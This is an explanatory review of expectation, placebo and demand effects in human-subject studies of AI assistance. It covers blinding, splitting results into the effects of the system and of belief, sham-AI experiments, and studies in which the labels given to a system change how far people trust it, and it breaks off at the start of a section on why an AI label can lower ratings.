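# Expectation and placebo effects in human studies of AI assistance and influence

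## What is an expectation effect, and when does it bias a study?

An expectation effect is a change in how people perform, feel or answer that comes from what they expect of a system, regardless of what the system does. Doctors have long known the medical version, in which patients improve after taking a pill with no active ingredient. The same problem arises in artificial intelligence (AI) research because participants usually know that they are using an AI and have some opinion of how good it is. Many of these experiments are human uplift studies, usually randomised trials, which measure how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. According to *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), such studies increasingly inform decisions about releasing and governing the most capable models.

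Suppose researchers ask 200 office workers to write a briefing note and toss a coin to decide who gets an AI writing tool. Everybody knows who has it. Graders mark the notes out of 100, and the workers with the tool average 66, compared with 50 for the rest. Because the tool was assigned at random, better writers could have ended up with it only by chance. But the tool's suggestions may not have produced all 16 points, because the two groups began to differ in other ways as soon as the workers learned their assignment.

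Workers who think the tool will raise their marks may persist longer with a hard paragraph, or they may relax, check less and get lower marks. Effort can also change for reasons other than expectation, such as a new tool being fun to use. Some workers will guess that the researchers want the tool to succeed and will try to help. Psychologists call it a demand effect when participants change their behaviour or answers because they have guessed what the researcher hopes to find. Martin Orne, the psychologist who introduced the idea around 1960, thought that participants played the "good subject" because they believed in science and wanted to help it, according to the review *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*.

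People also behave differently when they know someone is observing and assessing them, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Since the researchers observe both groups, this affects the difference between the groups only if one feels more closely watched, as it might if the tool records every keystroke.

Workers randomly assigned to go without the AI tool may react to missing out on it. A consensus statement on pain trials, *Research objectives and general considerations for pragmatic clinical trials of pain treatments*, names two reactions among people in the less attractive arm of a trial, "resentful demoralization" and "compensatory rivalry". Demoralised workers would put in less effort, widening the gap between the groups, while rivalrous workers would try to beat the tool, narrowing it. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on the main reporting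 guideline for randomised trials, people who know their assignment may also differ in how faithfully they follow instructions, what other help they seek and whether they drop out.

### Placebo effects, nocebo effects and blinding

When no working treatment is present, an expectation effect that improves an outcome is a placebo effect, and one that worsens it is a nocebo effect. Medical writers usually tie "nocebo" to a negative expectation, but the definition here depends only on the outcome. A worker who trusts a useless tool, stops checking and does worse therefore also shows a nocebo effect.

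Benedetti (2025), in *The concept of placebo/nocebo response and effect*, separates the placebo effect from the placebo response, which is everything that happens to patients after they take a placebo. The response includes natural recovery and regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. AI studies need the same distinction. Suppose researchers give some office workers a sham AI, a system that they describe as AI help but that does nothing. If the workers' second note is better than their first, practice may be the reason. To isolate the placebo effect, here the effect of believing they have AI help, researchers have to compare these workers with others who had no tool and were not promised one. Benedetti points out that most clinical trials lack such an untreated group and so cannot measure a placebo effect.

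Trials of migraine drugs provide an example of nocebo responses. Patients who took a placebo in trials of anticonvulsants reported loss of appetite and memory difficulties, which are typical side effects of anticonvulsants. Patients who took a placebo in trials of other migraine drugs did not report them.

An expectation can also have no effect. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) describes a computer-mouse experiment in which suggesting AI support raised people's expectations of the device but changed neither their ratings nor their performance.

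The classic defence is blinding, keeping participants, experimenters or graders from knowing who received which treatment. A study is open-label if the participants do know. The CONSORT commentary traces blinding to Benjamin Franklin, who exposed mesmerism, a fashionable eighteenth-century healing technique, as a sham by blindfolding people so that they could not tell when he was applying it. The commentary also warns against the phrase "double blind". Researchers surveyed the investigators behind 200 trials with this label and found 18 different combinations of people who had been blinded.

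In the briefing-note study, the researchers could hide from the graders which workers were assigned the AI tool, at least where the prose does not reveal it. This would keep the graders' opinions of AI from affecting the marks, but it would not change the workers' expectations. Hiding the tool from the workers is much harder. The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed often considered blinding participants infeasible because using an AI system is explicit, conversational and central to the task.

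### Placebo studies and placebo-controlled studies

Placebo studies and placebo-controlled studies deal with different parts of the problem. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) defines the first as comparing a sham with a baseline, and the second as comparing a sham with a working system.

A placebo study can show whether belief alone has an effect, and it needs no working system. In Kosch and colleagues' own word-puzzle experiments, nobody received any AI help. A placebo-controlled study measures what a working system adds when both groups believe they have help. Because both groups share that belief, the study cannot measure how much the belief contributed. Kosch and colleagues also searched a large computing library for work on placebo effects in human-computer interaction and kept 27 publications. Only four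 were placebo-controlled studies. The others were placebo studies or papers that only acknowledged placebo effects as a possible problem.

Most uplift research belongs to neither kind. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, 15 were randomised trials comparing people who had access to a language model with a control group. In medical terms, this compares treatment with no treatment. *Contextual effects*, a paper on how to quantify the parts of a treatment's effect, explains that such a comparison mixes the specific effect of the treatment with the effect of the context around it.

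A separate placebo study can measure the effect of belief, but subtracting that effect from the uplift result works only if belief has the same effect on people with a working tool as on people with a useless one.

### Splitting a result into system and belief

Let Y(a,b) be the average outcome when people have system a and hold belief b. The value of a is 1 for a working system and 0 for no system or a sham, and b is 1 if people believe they have AI help and 0 if they believe they do not. This notation adapts that of *Distinguishing immunological and behavioral effects of vaccination* (Stensrud, Nevo and Obolski, 2023), which indexes the outcome by the treatment and by the message participants receive about it. The message matches the belief only if participants accept what the researchers tell them. Researchers test this with a manipulation check, a question about what participants believed.

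The figures below are invented. They extend the briefing-note study to all four combinations.

| | Believes there is no AI help (b = 0) | Believes there is AI help (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No working system (a = 0) | 50 | 53 |
| Working system (a = 1) | 60 | 66 |

The workers who score 53 have a sham. Those who score 60 have the real tool without knowing it, perhaps because the researchers built its suggestions silently into an ordinary text editor. The open-label study compares only the corners, Y(1,1) and Y(0,0), and its difference of 16 has three parts:

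- the system alone: Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) = 60 − 50 = 10
- the belief alone: Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) = 53 − 50 = 3
- their interaction: Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0) = 66 − 60 − 53 + 50 = 3

The interaction is any effect that the system and the belief have together beyond the sum of their separate effects. It could arise if workers who trust the tool try more of its suggestions, which helps only when the suggestions are good.

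Now suppose the researchers add a sham control and tell both groups that they have AI help. They would report an effect of 66 − 53 = 13. The sham removes the 3 points that belief produces alone but leaves the interaction in. The tool's effect is therefore 13 points among people who believe they have AI help and 10 among people who do not know the tool is there. Because belief adds 3 points without the tool and 6 with it, subtracting the result of a side experiment would not have worked.

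The interaction can also be negative. If Y(1,1) were 61 instead of 66, the open-label difference would be 11, the sham-controlled difference 8 and the interaction −2, so a sham-controlled study would understate the 10 points that the tool adds without expectation. The same problem can arise in placebo-controlled drug trials, which rely on the assumption that expectation and drug effects add up. Where they do not, subtracting the placebo result over- or underestimates the drug effect, as the review *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* explains. Lund, Vase and colleagues (2014) tested the assumption in *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*. They gave 48 healthy volunteers painful injections and independently varied whether a local anaesthetic was present and what they told the volunteers about it. Hammami, Hammami and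 colleagues (2016), in *Drug\*placebo interaction effect may bias clinical trials interpretation*, looked for an interaction with the antihistamine hydroxyzine in 480 volunteers.

An experiment that fills all four cells is called a balanced placebo design. Researchers have used it to study nicotine, alcohol, caffeine and treatments for nausea, but it requires misleading some participants, which Stensrud and colleagues consider ethically problematic for vaccines. An ordinary blinded trial avoids this by telling all participants that they may receive either treatment. Their beliefs about which one they received then fall somewhere between 0 and 1, so the trial's result in the briefing-note example may be neither 10 nor 13.

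Belief can also make a treatment look less effective, as it can with vaccines. Some people who know they are vaccinated meet more people and so expose themselves to more infection. This offsets part of the biological protection, so the vaccine looks weaker in open use than in a blinded trial. An open-label AI study could similarly understate a system's benefit if users who trust it stop correcting its mistakes.

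### When expectation counts as bias

Whether the extra points in an open-label result are an error depends on the estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. Drug regulators and companies adopted a formal framework for estimands in 2019. It requires researchers to specify the treatments, the outcome variables, the target population, the summary measure and how they will handle events that occur after treatment begins (Zeng, 2026, *Interpreting the Estimand Framework From a Causal Inference Perspective*). In AI studies, the treatment is usually the first source of difficulty, because "access to the tool" can mean the software alone or the software together with the knowledge of having it.

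To find out what the model can do, a researcher should hold belief constant and compare Y(1,b) with Y(0,b). If the question is instead what happens when people knowingly use the model, the researcher should compare Y(1,1) with Y(0,0), and 16 is the right answer.

In a randomized study, expectation is a mediator rather than a confounder, though writers on AI often call it a confound. A confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, and random assignment leaves no such cause. Loewinger, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking*, about trials of psychedelic drugs, where patients can almost always tell what they took. Expectation forms after assignment and passes on part of the treatment's effect, so the average difference between the groups is a valid estimate of the total effect, though that may not be the effect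 the reader cares about. For readers who want to exclude expectation's influence, Loewinger and colleagues recommend the controlled direct effect, which is the difference between treatment and control when everyone's expectation is fixed at the same level. In the briefing-note example, this effect is 10 at low expectation and 13 at high expectation, so a researcher who reports it has to name the level.

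The argument for removing expectation effects is that they may not generalize. Enthusiasm for AI varies between populations and may fade as people get used to a tool, so a gain that depends on it could fade too. Expectation can also distort comparisons between models. If one team introduces its model as a breakthrough and another presents a rival as a prototype, the difference between their results reflects the introductions as well as the models. Paskov and colleagues therefore see a threat to validity when readers treat uplift estimates as measures of model capability alone, or compare studies that framed the AI differently.

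Outside a laboratory, however, people know when they are using a chatbot, so their expectations are part of its real-world effect. The CONSORT commentary notes that blinding makes a trial less like ordinary care, in which patients know what they are taking. The consensus statement on pain trials accepts placebo effects as part of a treatment's real-world effectiveness for many practical questions. Stensrud and colleagues likewise regard a vaccine's total effect, including the effect of knowing one has received it, as relevant to policy. By the same reasoning, a government that wants to know whether a new model would help amateurs carry out a dangerous procedure should include the effect of the confidence it gives them, since real users would have that confidence too.

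This second argument justifies counting expectations that people would also have in ordinary use, but not reactions that exist only because there is a study. For example, an office worker who has never had an AI tool is in a different position from one who has just seen a colleague get it by random assignment. Demand effects and the control group's disappointment therefore remain biases under either estimand.

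An open label does not guarantee that expectations differ. Loewinger and colleagues imagine a comparison of two vitamin E supplements in which participants know which one they take but have no reason to prefer either. A comparison of two chatbots with equal reputations might come close to this. Evidence from medicine on whether open-label trials exaggerate effects is also mixed. According to the CONSORT commentary, lack of blinding has usually been associated with exaggerated effects in trials where blinding was possible, but several investigations found no such pattern, and the danger is greatest for subjective outcomes such as pain. *The impact of blinding on trial results* reports that MetaBLIND, an earlier study of many trials, had results too imprecise to rule out either overestimation or underestimation. An open label is therefore a reason to ask how large the expectation effect could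 be, but it does not justify discounting a result by a standard amount.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

Researchers who look for an expectation effect often find no statistically significant difference. This does not show that there is no effect, because data compatible with zero may be equally compatible with an effect large enough to matter.

Suppose the researchers in the invented example compare 50 workers who use the sham with 50 who have no tool, and individual marks have a standard deviation of 15. They observe a difference of 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to 7. That interval includes both zero and the true effect of 3, so the study was too small to distinguish between them.

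Researchers can use an equivalence test to check whether any effect is too small to matter. Before collecting data, they choose the smallest effect that would matter, say 2 points in either direction. They then test whether they can reject both an effect of +2 or more and one of −2 or less. In the usual version, they reject both if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2. With 50 workers per group, the interval runs from about −4 to 6, so the result is inconclusive. With 1,000 per group and an observed difference of half a point, it would run from about −0.6 to 1.6, and the researchers could conclude that any effect is smaller than 2 points.

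Bayesian methods can make a similar distinction. Kosch and colleagues computed Bayes factors, which measure how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another, for several non-significant results. One Bayes factor was 1.2 in favour of no difference, which they attributed to too little information. Another, for actual puzzle performance, was 7.7, which is moderate support for no difference.

In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) told some of their 2,252 online participants what the researchers expected to find. In one experiment, participants divided a dollar between themselves and a stranger, and some read that the researchers expected them to give more than usual. Of this group, 57% thought the hypothesis was about large gifts, compared with 14% of the control group. They gave 35 cents on average,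 compared with 32 in the control group, a non-significant difference of 0.13 standard deviations. The 95% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.31, so this result alone doesn't rule out the effect of 0.26 that an earlier experiment with the same game had found. Pooling all three experiments narrows the interval for such encouraging cues to between −0.05 and 0.17. In a separate Bayesian analysis, Woodley and colleagues concluded that demand effects in these tasks typically stay below 0.20 standard deviations in either direction.

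Whether 0.20 is small enough depends on the result. With a standard deviation of 15, it corresponds to 3 points on the briefing-note scale. An expectation effect of that size could account for most of a 4-point gain but not for a 16-point gain.

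## Do people perform better when they believe an AI is helping them?

Several experiments have given people a sham AI and compared how they did with and without it. Participants usually expect to do better with the sham and sometimes believe afterwards that they did, but their measured performance, such as the number of puzzles they solve, changes little or not at all. The distinction between believed and measured improvement matters because some researchers use "placebo effect" for a belief in improvement that persists after the task, even if performance stayed the same.

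### Word puzzles and the correlation with expectation

Kosch and colleagues asked people online to rearrange letters into English words, with 45 seconds for each word. In their first experiment, everyone read about three set-ups, and then the researchers told them which one they would use. One group heard that the puzzles would not adapt to them, a second that the difficulty would depend on their errors, and a third that an AI would read their heart rate and emotions through the webcam and choose puzzles to suit them. All three groups actually solved the same 20 puzzles in random order. The researchers recruited 369 people and analysed data from 255, after excluding many who misunderstood the instructions.

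The group given the error-based story had higher expectations for its performance than the control group and rated its performance higher afterwards. The group given the more elaborate webcam story did not differ significantly from the control group in either rating. Neither story significantly changed accuracy, which was 70.6% in the control group, 71.1% with the error-based story and 67.6% with the webcam story.

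The second experiment used only the webcam story. The researchers analysed data from 75 of the 100 recruits. Each person attempted 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 40 without it. On average, they expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it, and after the task they still believed they had performed better with it. But they solved 61.2% of the puzzles with the sham AI and 60.8% without it.

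Expectation and performance were nevertheless correlated. In the first experiment, people who expected to do well tended to solve more puzzles (r = 0.25), and the correlation was strongest in the webcam group (r = 0.40). In the second, people who expected a larger advantage from the AI tended to show one (r = 0.28). Kosch and colleagues regard this as partial support for an effect on performance.

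This correlation does not establish a placebo effect, because the researchers randomly assigned the stories but not how strongly each person believed them. Someone who is good at word puzzles will expect to do well and then do well, with or without a story about AI. Comparing people with themselves, as the second experiment did, removes differences in general skill but leaves other explanations. Some participants may have noticed they were improving during the first 40 puzzles. They would then have expected to solve more of the second 40, and done so, whichever condition came second. Those who believed most in the AI may also have tried less hard without it, which would be an expectation effect but not a gain from the sham.

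The randomized part of the design is a better test of whether expectations improve performance. In the second experiment, the webcam story raised expectations, and average accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −5 to +6. This estimate is less precise than planned because Kosch and colleagues had assumed that the difference between a person's two scores would have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, but their published test result implies about 25. Even if the correlation with people's forecasts were entirely causal, the expected gain would be only about 2 points, too small for this experiment to detect.

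### Risk-taking with a sham brain interface

Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) studied risk-taking instead of performance in *The placebo effect of human augmentation*. They fitted 30 people with an electrode cap and told them that an AI would read their brain activity and play inaudible sounds to sharpen their thinking. The cap only recorded signals, and no sound played.

Participants then played a card game with the system supposedly on and supposedly off. They saw the cards face up for one second before the computer shuffled them too fast for anyone to follow. They then turned over cards one at a time and could stop whenever they liked. Each good card gained them 10 or 30 points, and a bad card lost them 250 or 750. The computer fixed in advance when a bad card would appear, so the points could not reflect skill. The researchers measured how many cards people were willing to turn over.

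The 27 people in the analysis expected to score 480 points with the system on and 347 with it off. The evidence that they still believed in the improvement after playing is weaker. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement that they did better with the system was 4.81 before the game and 4.44 after it. Villa and colleagues compared these averages with a neutral value of 3, but the scale's midpoint is 4, so the rating after the game is not clearly positive. Average agreement that the system had improved their performance was also close to the midpoint, at 4.11.

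The paper's subtitle states that anticipating augmentation increases risk-taking, but the direct comparison does not establish this. The coefficient for the description was 0.42 cards (95% interval −0.19 to 1.01). The statistical model coded the two conditions as 1 and −1, so the difference between them is twice the coefficient, or about 0.8 cards per round (−0.4 to 2.0). Villa and colleagues call any difference negligible, but the interval includes a modest increase.

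They did find an interaction with expectation (0.72, interval 0.12 to 1.32). The more points people expected to gain from the sham, the more cards they turned over when they thought it was on. This has the same weakness as the correlation in the word-puzzle experiments, since nobody assigned those expectations at random. People eager to please the experimenter, for instance, might both forecast a large gain and play more boldly when they thought the system was on.

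### Faster responses in a letter task

The main evidence that belief alone can improve measured performance comes from Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*. In the lab, participants saw a letter for 50 milliseconds before a scribbled pattern replaced it, then pressed a key to show which of two similar letters, such as E and F, they had seen. They wore electrodes on their fingers, and the researchers told them that an AI would adjust the pace of the task to their stress and performance for one half of the session and be off for the other. In fact, the pace was random throughout.

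The final sample contained 64 people. Across their forecasts before the task and their estimates after it, they credited themselves with an average of 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI and 130 without. Their ratings of whether the AI had improved their performance were close to neutral.

The researchers excluded six people from the measured results because they had not followed the task properly. The remaining 58 took an average of 604 milliseconds to respond with the sham on and 611 with it off. They answered 90.07% of trials correctly with it on and 89.35% with it off. Practice had a larger effect on speed, making responses 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first.

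People can often respond faster by being less careful, so Kloft and colleagues used a drift-diffusion model to find out what had changed. The model describes a decision between two options as follows:

1. Seeing the letter and moving the finger take a certain amount of time, whatever the decision. This is the non-decision time, τ.
2. In between, the person gathers evidence, which starts between two boundaries, one for each answer. It drifts towards the correct boundary at an average speed ν, the drift rate, while random noise pushes it in both directions.
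3. The person decides when the evidence reaches a boundary. Noise sometimes carries it to the wrong one, which produces an error.
4. The distance between the boundaries, α, represents caution. Wider boundaries require more evidence, so decisions take longer but are more often correct.

If the evidence starts halfway between the boundaries and the noise has a standard size of 1, then:

- accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−να))
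- mean decision time = (α / 2ν) × (1 − e^(−να)) / (1 + e^(−να))

Suppose that ν, the rate at which a person gathers evidence, is 2 and α, the amount of evidence they require before deciding, is 1.1, with time in seconds. Accuracy is then 90.0% and a decision takes 220 milliseconds on average. Raising ν to 2.1 improves both, to 91.0% and 215 milliseconds. Raising α to 1.2 instead increases accuracy to 91.7% but slows decisions to 250 milliseconds. A change in caution alone therefore can't make a person both faster and more accurate.

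Kloft and colleagues estimated these quantities from the pattern of response times for correct and wrong answers. With the sham AI on, people gathered evidence faster (a higher drift rate) and had slightly wider decision boundaries. Their non-decision time was also shorter, especially if they had read a negative description of the AI. Earlier work links confidence to the drift rate, so the researchers suggest that people may have felt more confident.

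The standardised difference in response time was 0.12, meaning that the average difference was 12% of the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two averages. With 58 people, an ordinary paired test would give t = 0.12 × √58, or about 0.9, which is far from significant. The corresponding 95% interval runs from about 8 milliseconds slower to 22 milliseconds faster.

The published analysis gives a much narrower interval because it uses more than 22,000 individual responses. It allows people to differ in their overall speed but not in how much the sham affects them. Such an analysis can show that these people were faster with the sham on, but it overstates how certain we can be that others would be too. The drift-diffusion model, as the paper describes it, has the same structure. It produced a larger standardised difference of 0.74, but the practice effect also grew, from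 0.39 to 1.21, probably because the model's predictions vary less than real response times.

When Kloft and colleagues revealed the deception and asked participants whether they had believed in the AI, 27 of the 64 said yes, 27 said partially and 10 said no. The difference in response time did not vary with these answers. If belief caused the improvement, it should have been smaller among people who did not believe. People may have misreported their earlier belief after learning the truth, or the on-screen message that the AI was active may have made them more alert whether or not they believed it. The comparison was also weak, because ten disbelievers are too few to show whether a 7-millisecond effect varies with belief.

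Kloft and colleagues argue that demand effects cannot explain the result, because people who had read that the AI harmed performance also did better when they thought it was on. This makes a demand effect less likely but does not rule one out, since participants may assume that researchers studying an AI want it to work, whatever the instructions say. The design also cannot show whether thinking the AI was on improved performance or thinking it was off worsened it.

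In Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, concludes that many studies in the field may have been skewed in favour of AI systems. That concern is reasonable for studies that rely on what people expect or report, but the letter task provides only weak support for it in studies that measure performance.

### Negative descriptions and nocebo effects

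Kloft and colleagues had also hoped to produce a nocebo effect. They told 33 of the 64 participants that the AI was unreliable and risky, and had reduced performance and increased stress in earlier users. The other 31 read that it was reliable and had improved performance. Both groups expected to do better with the AI than without it, which the researchers call an "AI performance bias".

The negative description did not make people pessimistic, but it may still have had some influence. Expectations were about half a point lower on the seven-point scale among people who read it than among those who read the positive one, with an interval from roughly zero to one point.

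The researchers then recruited 95 people online and analysed data from 90 of them, all of whom read the negative description and predicted their performance. Of these, 46 could continue only after correctly answering questions about the description, while the other 44 could continue whatever they answered.

| Expected performance with the AI | Neutral value | No correct answers required | Correct answers required |
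|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance (1 to 7) | 4 | 5.11 | 4.59 |
| Speed (0 to 100) | 50 | 70 | 61 |
| Extra correct answers out of 200 | 0 | 20 | 3 |

Making sure people understood the warning lowered their expectations on all three measures. They no longer expected significantly more correct answers, but they still expected to be faster and to do better overall. Some of the optimism in the first study may therefore have come from people who had not understood the warning, but not all of it.

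When the researchers asked participants to explain their forecasts, about half of the statements expressed trust in AI or described it as a helpful assistant. Participants seem to have relied more on their existing beliefs about AI than on what they had just read about this system. People can also expect too much of AI that works. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared people's predictions with the time and effort that 1,001 other people needed for tasks with or without the language model GPT-4o. It found that people overestimated the benefits of AI on simple tasks.

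Negative expectations can apparently harm performance with other technologies. Kloft and colleagues cite an experiment by Halbhuber and colleagues in which descriptions of network delay made computer-game players perform worse. Players already know that delay hurts their performance, whereas a warning that an AI will make people perform worse contradicts what many of them believe.

### A sham mouse and a sham screen

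In the computer-mouse experiment from *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, 28 students clicked back and forth between targets of different sizes and distances, using the same ordinary mouse in three conditions. In one, they thought an AI was predicting and correcting their movements. In another, they also rested their left hand on a fake sensor that supposedly read their heart rate and perspiration. The researchers even staged a connection error to make the set-up convincing. When they asked about deception at the end, none of the students reported suspecting it.

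On a seven-point scale, participants' expected performance rose from 3.61 with the ordinary mouse to 5.57 with the predictive AI and 5.64 with the sensor. Measured performance barely changed. The main measure was throughput, which divides the difficulty of a movement, in bits, by the time it takes and so combines speed with accuracy. Throughput was 5.54 bits per second with the ordinary mouse, 5.57 with the predictive AI and 5.60 with the sensor. Error rates were 9.0%, 8.2% and 9.0%, and neither perceived workload nor participants' ratings of their own performance changed significantly. But in interviews, several participants described the predictive mouse as smoother or faster.

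Usability ratings fell from 83 out of 100 with the ordinary mouse to 73 with the sensor. One test found a significant difference between the three conditions, but a second test, better suited to the unevenly distributed ratings, did not. Even if the fall is real, it may not be a nocebo effect, because keeping one hand on a sensor could be annoying in itself.

The researchers planned the sample to detect an effect that is medium-sized by statistical convention. Their published figures imply an 80% chance of detecting a change in throughput of about 0.19 bits per second, or 3.5%, and a change in the error rate of about 1.6 percentage points. They could easily have missed anything smaller. The 7-millisecond difference in the letter task is only 1.1% of the response time, so the mouse experiment does not contradict that result.

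*The Illusion of Performance* (Bosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2024) tested expectations about a computer screen rather than an AI. The researchers told 18 people that the screen refreshed its image either 60 or 240 times a second and varied the true rate independently, as in a balanced placebo design. People expected to click faster at the higher stated rate and thought afterwards that they had, whatever the true rate. These ratings are hard to interpret because the questions named the stated rate, and people could answer from what they already knew about screens.

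Neither the stated refresh rate nor the true one had a significant effect on clicking times, so the experiment did not show that its task could detect a real improvement. The real improvement may be tiny. In *Investigating the Effect of Display Refresh Rate on First-Person Shooting Games*, Qin and Zhu (2024) tested 26 players at five refresh rates from 30 to 240 Hz and found a significant effect on performance only at 30 Hz.

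### Changing the description of a working language model

A sham chatbot would be hard to disguise because users would soon notice that it could not answer their questions. Experimenters can instead give participants a working language model and vary how they describe it, which shows how expectations affect people who have real help.

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models. An introductory page described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker model from the same family, so someone using GPT-3.5 might think it was GPT-5. Participants then used the model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent humorous acronyms.

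People who had read an inflated description of the model rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale before using it, compared with 4.79 among those who had read a deflated one. The gap narrowed with use but did not close. The inflated description also led people to send more and shorter messages while working on the acronyms, and to submit text closer to the model's own wording.

Morabito and colleagues conclude that work quality depended only on the model's true capability. Each step up in capability raised quality by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step up in how the model was described, from deflated to accurate or from accurate to inflated, raised it by 0.14, which was not statistically significant. However, going from a deflated to an inflated description is two steps, or 0.28 standard deviations, and the published p-value implies a 95% interval for that difference of about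 −0.2 to 0.8.

GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores correlated with those of human raters at only 0.30, about as well as the raters agreed with one another. Such noisy grades add to the uncertainty because they make a real effect harder to detect.

Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, found a similar effect on ratings. They offered people a choice between a model with five stars for performance and an energy-saving one with three stars. Both were GPT-4o mini. Among the 173 people who saw the energy labels, the 68 who chose the three-star model were less satisfied with it and rated its quality lower than the others rated the five-star model. Both groups wrote a similar number of prompts. Klesel and Messer call the difference in ratings a placebo effect, but people chose their own model, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The study did not measure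 performance.

### How large the effect could be

The table below gives the sham-AI results in standard deviations of individual performance. Positive numbers mean people did better with the sham. The intervals are approximate because they are based on rounded means and published test results. The card game is left out because it had no measure of skill.

| Experiment | People | Difference | 95% interval |
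|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles, error-based story (Kosch and colleagues) | 177 | 0.03 | −0.26 to 0.33 |
| Word puzzles, webcam story, first experiment | 162 | −0.20 | −0.51 to 0.11 |
| Word puzzles, webcam story, second experiment | 75 | 0.02 | −0.27 to 0.31 |
| Letter task, response speed (Kloft and colleagues) | 58 | 0.08 | −0.10 to 0.26 |
| Mouse, predictive AI, throughput | 28 | 0.04 | −0.16 to 0.24 |
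| Mouse, sensor, throughput | 28 | 0.09 | −0.11 to 0.29 |

Every interval includes zero, and none extends above about a third of a standard deviation. The average benefit, weighted by each experiment's precision, is roughly 0.04 standard deviations, with an interval from about −0.06 to 0.15. This assumes the effect is the same in all of these tasks, which may not be true. On the briefing-note scale from the previous section, where marks have a standard deviation of 15, the average would be about half a point and the upper limit about 2 points.

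These figures come from short tasks in which extra effort could do little to improve performance. Participants had 45 seconds for a word and 1.5 seconds for a letter. Someone writing a report or debugging a program can keep going for another hour or give up early, so expectations could help or hurt more there. The figures also measure the effect of belief when there is no working system. For people who have real help, the best available estimate comes from Morabito and colleagues, and its interval includes both no effect and a large one.

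## Do labels and descriptions change how much people trust and rely on a system?

A description of an AI system can change how much people trust the system even if the description doesn't help them perform better. Researchers study this with label experiments, in which everyone gets the same content or system and only the stated source or description differs. The labels often change what people say about a system, such as how competent or caring it seems. Their effects on what people do, such as following the system's advice or choosing it over a human, are more varied.

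### What people say about a system

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023) asked 310 people to talk to a mental-health chatbot for about half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, some read that the chatbot had no motives, some that it cared about their well-being, and some that it was manipulative and would try to deceive them. The chatbot was built on the language model GPT-3 for 160 participants, and the other 150 used ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

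The GPT-3 users rated their agreement with statements about the chatbot from 1 to 7. These were the average ratings:

| Statement | Described as caring | Described as having no motives | Described as manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| It is empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| It gave effective mental-health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| It was generally helpful | 4.96 | 4.24 | 4.50 |

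The descriptions significantly changed every rating in the table except general helpfulness. The gap in trust between the caring and manipulative descriptions was about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by the usual convention. Calling the chatbot manipulative lowered trust but barely changed the other ratings, perhaps because many people did not believe the warning. Fewer than half of those who read it thought the chatbot was malicious, according to Zewe's *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, an article from the university's news service.

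None of these ratings changed significantly among the ELIZA users. Their average trust was between 1.8 and 2.0 whichever description they had read, and they agreed strongly that the program often said things that made no sense. A description therefore seems to affect ratings only when the system is good enough to make it believable. The ELIZA result also makes it less likely that the GPT-3 users were only repeating the description to please the researchers, since the ELIZA users had the same reason to do so. It doesn't rule out that possibility, because ELIZA may have been too obviously bad for anyone to praise.

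A single word can change how people see a system. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, asked each of 397 people about one of ten terms that researchers use for decision-making software. People considered "artificial intelligence" more complex, less familiar and harder for humans to control than a "computer", but about equally competent. They considered an "algorithm" less competent than "artificial intelligence".

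The term used for the software did not significantly affect how people compared it with a human on 13 specific tasks. The estimated difference between "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence" was 0.04 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.3.

In a second experiment, 622 people read a short story in which either a human manager or software assigned maintenance work in a factory or evaluated call-centre staff. They trusted software called an "algorithm" more than software called "artificial intelligence" and thought its decisions were fairer, although people in the first experiment had considered "artificial intelligence" more competent. The term affected answers to single questions about trust and fairness but not scores on a seven-item scale of procedural justice.

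Langer and colleagues based the stories on an earlier study, which had found no significant difference in trust between an algorithm and a human manager who assigned work. They also found no significant difference when they called the software a "computer program" or a "robot". When they called it an "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence", people trusted it significantly less than the manager. This shows that a study's conclusion can depend on a word that the researchers may have picked without much thought. It doesn't prove that the terms differ, since one result can be significant and another not even if the two are similar.

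### Why an AI label can lower ratings

The sham-AI experiments mostly found that people expected AI to help them. But people often rate the same medical advice or emotional support lower if they think an AI wrote it.

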